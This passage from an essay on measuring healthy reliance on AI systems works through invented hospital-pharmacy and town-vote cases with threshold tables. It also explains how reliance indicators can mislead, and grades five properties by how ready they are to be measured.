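Suppose everyone uses the system and accepts 30 per cent of its wrong answers. If those misses are spread evenly across the errors, 30 per cent of the group is wrong on each one and the majority is right. But if everyone misses the same 30 errors in every 100, the majority is wrong on those 30. The average b is 30 per cent in both cases, so the tester also needs b for each question.

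Other substitutions are not legitimate. Being able to check a source does not make up for poor error sensitivity if nobody checks it. Compensation cannot undo an injury or rerun a vote. High accuracy does not replace recourse, because the people misled by a source that is right 99 per cent of the time still have no remedy. A very low error rate can justify looser thresholds, as it does for calculators, but the tester should say so when setting them.

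Karnatak and colleagues might object to any substitution, since they hold that strength in one condition cannot compensate for failure in another. Their objection is sound when the extra strength does nothing about the failure, such as better citations in a system that ignores some patients' questions. It is weaker when someone else provides the protection that the user can't. They seem to allow something similar when a company cannot disclose how its system reached an answer. In that case, they would accept other audit mechanisms, ways to contest the answer or summaries of the evidence as grounds for calling the system trustworthy.

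### A hospital pharmacy and a town vote

These two cases and their numbers are invented. In the first, hospital pharmacy staff put every prescription through an AI interaction checker that outside auditors test each month. A second pharmacist then reviews each prescription using a separate drug reference, without seeing the checker's answer. In the second, a town of 10,000 voters is about to decide on a ballot measure, and most of them ask the same AI assistant about it. The tester uses only factual questions whose answers both campaigns accept, such as who would pay a new tax, and leaves out whether the measure is a good idea.

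| Measurement | Pharmacy | Pharmacy threshold | Town | Town threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 60 a day | – | 3 in total | – |
| Source's answers that are correct | 99% | 98% | 95% | 85% |
| Correct answers that users accept | 99% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 60% | At most 30% | 90% | At most 50% |
| Claims that a separate source settles | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
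| Reported errors corrected in time | 95% (within a week) | 90% | 10% (before polling day) | 80% |
| Extra fall in deference after a good warning | 76 points | 50 points | 5 points | 30 points |
| People who use the largest source | 100% | At most 40% | 70% | At most 40% |

The threshold for the source's accuracy is the accuracy of what people used before. The pharmacists looked up interactions by hand and were right 98 per cent of the time. The voters relied on an official leaflet, the local newspaper and one another, and were right 85 per cent of the time.

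A warning test measures the extra fall in deference, which is how much more deference falls on the subject of the warning than on other subjects. When the pharmacists learned that the checker had failed tests on newborns, their deference fell from 98 to 20 per cent on newborns but only from 98 to 96 per cent on adults, an extra fall of 76 points. When voters learned that the assistant had misstated the measure's cost, their deference fell by 8 points on cost and 3 points on everything else, an extra fall of 5 points.

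The pharmacy fails two thresholds because its staff accept too many wrong answers and all use one source. The second pharmacist can compensate for both weaknesses. In 10,000 answers, the checker makes 100 errors, and the staff accept 60 of them. Tests show that the second pharmacist catches 80 per cent of the errors the staff have accepted, so about 12 reach patients. The old method produced 200 errors, and the same second check let 40 through.

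If the hospital dismissed the second pharmacist, about 60 errors would reach patients, more than reached them before it had the checker. The same could happen gradually if she began to read the checker's answer first. The pharmacy's dependence is healthy, but only while she works separately, so the profile should include her results.

Voters who ask the assistant have also become more accurate, answering about 93 per cent of two-option questions correctly, compared with 85 per cent before. But if the assistant gives everyone the same answer, and 15 per cent of the other voters are wrong, each of its errors leaves 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.15, or about 68 per cent, of the town wrong. Suppose it wrongly says that tenants will pay the tax. If one in ten of the 6,300 people who believe it switched from yes to no, a result of 5,600 to 4,400 in favour would become 5,030 to 4,970 against.

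The town has no substitute for the missing protection. Most claims are easy to check against the measure's public text, but hardly any voters read it. A correction after polling day would be too late. The town's election office could help by asking the assistant common questions every day during the campaign, publishing its errors and pressing the developer to fix them.

The pharmacists' case is healthier than the voters', even though the pharmacists ask far more questions and all depend on one system. A formula could easily rank the two cases the wrong way round. If the tester converts the results for the five properties so that higher is better, the pharmacy scores 40, 95, 95, 76 and 0, and the town scores 10, 80, 10, 5 and 30. The arithmetic mean is 61 for the pharmacy and 27 for the town. But the geometric mean is 0 for the pharmacy and 16 for the town, because the pharmacy scores zero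 for independence and the formula doesn't include the second pharmacist.

### How an indicator goes wrong

An indicator can reward pointless checking. If it counts checks, a user who verifies every restaurant's opening hours but never verifies a medication dose would score well. The indicator has this fault if people spend more time checking but no fewer harmful errors get through. The tester can correct it by counting only checks that are worth the time they take, or by reporting the number of serious errors caught per hour. Karnatak and colleagues similarly argue that an interface should slow users down in proportion to the risk of relying on the answer, since too much friction gets in the way of reliance that may be justified.

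Developers can also raise a score by adding citations. A tester can detect this when the number of citations rises but the share of claims that a separate source settles does not. Karnatak and colleagues describe a test by Magesh and colleagues (2025) of three AI legal research tools built to cite authoritative sources. The tools gave fabricated or unsupported material in response to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, and some of the cases they cited were real but did not support the claim. The tester should therefore sample claims instead of counting citations, and trace the sources back to their origins.

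Results become outdated when the model changes. On the same 100 questions, Vardi and Sedoc found 78 recommendations with No Warrant from GPT-4.1 nano, 47 from GPT-5.4 mini and 25 from GPT-5.6 Sol, so a result for one OpenAI model is a poor guide to another. Two of the Llama models from their main study were no longer available to them for a later test, and they had to use a different one. A tester can detect outdated results by putting a short, private set of questions to the system every week and watching for a jump in the results. Each profile should carry an expiry date, and a change of version should trigger a new test. Users may need testing again too, because habits they formed with a weak system may not suit a strong one, or the reverse.

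Some indicators depend on data that only the company holds. It is a warning sign if outsiders can't reproduce a figure, or if the company stops publishing it when it gets worse. Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's own data to study 1.5 million conversations, but their results cover only that company's chatbot. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so they had to study trends using conversations that users had rated. Auditors may also find that the old data they ask for no longer exists.

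European law may partly correct this. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* says OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include independent audits and data access for vetted researchers. OpenAI must also assess risks to elections, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, but it might never examine the risk to a single town's ballot. The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Answers that involve no search may therefore fall outside them. Where the law gives no access, researchers can use test accounts and donated logs.

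Finally, an indicator can make under-reliance look healthy. A test that measures only over-reliance, for example, gives a perfect score to someone who rejects all AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Thirteen specifically measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Better information may not reduce under-reliance, since *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people kept rejecting correct advice even when it came with explanations.

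The fault appears when a score improves even though people accept fewer correct answers. Suppose a stern warning in the pharmacy cut acceptance of wrong answers from 60 to 40 per cent, and of correct ones from 99 to 85 per cent. In 10,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the staff would reject 20 more wrong answers and 1,386 more correct ones. Reporting both acceptance rates lets the tester judge whether catching 20 more errors is worth the extra work.

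### Which properties are ready to measure

The United Nations set a useful precedent for grading indicators by readiness when it began to track its Sustainable Development Goals and sorted the indicators into three tiers. In UNSD's *Introduction to indicator tiers*, Tier I indicators had an established method and regular data, Tier II had a method but no regular data, and Tier III had no established method. IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026) lists 165 indicators in Tier I, 61 in Tier II, none in Tier III, and another eight with components in different tiers. The tiers describe readiness, not importance, and a low grade can be a reason to develop a method.

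| Property | Readiness | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Error sensitivity | Measurable now, for questions with an answer key | Agreement on a standard measure; tests with real users |
| Re-checkability | Measurable now | Timed checks by people who resemble the system's users |
| Recourse | Partly measurable now, partly with company data | Records of who received a false answer and whether anyone warned them |
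| Control over one's own trust | Not yet measurable | A validated test, and evidence that it predicts behaviour outside the laboratory |
| Independence | Measurable with company data | Which model each product uses, how many people ask it about each subject, and who reports errors |

Error sensitivity has the most research behind it, but Raees and Papangelis found that researchers measure it in many different ways. Twenty of the 22 experiments they reviewed tested novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven used simulated AI. Most also asked people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, a design that suits a pharmacist better than a patient who has no answer of her own.

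Outsiders can already partly measure recourse and independence. They can report errors and time the corrections, or ask several systems the same questions and count how often they fail on the same ones. They cannot easily find out how many people each failure reached.

Of the five properties, control over one's own trust is the least ready to be measured. Researchers could run warning experiments now, but if a warning makes someone defer less on an invented patient's case, that may not predict what she does about her own tablets months later. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time. Until someone validates a test, testers should mark this property "not measured" in a profile. A zero would imply, without evidence, that users lack this control, and if testers left the row out, readers might assume that the other four properties were enough.
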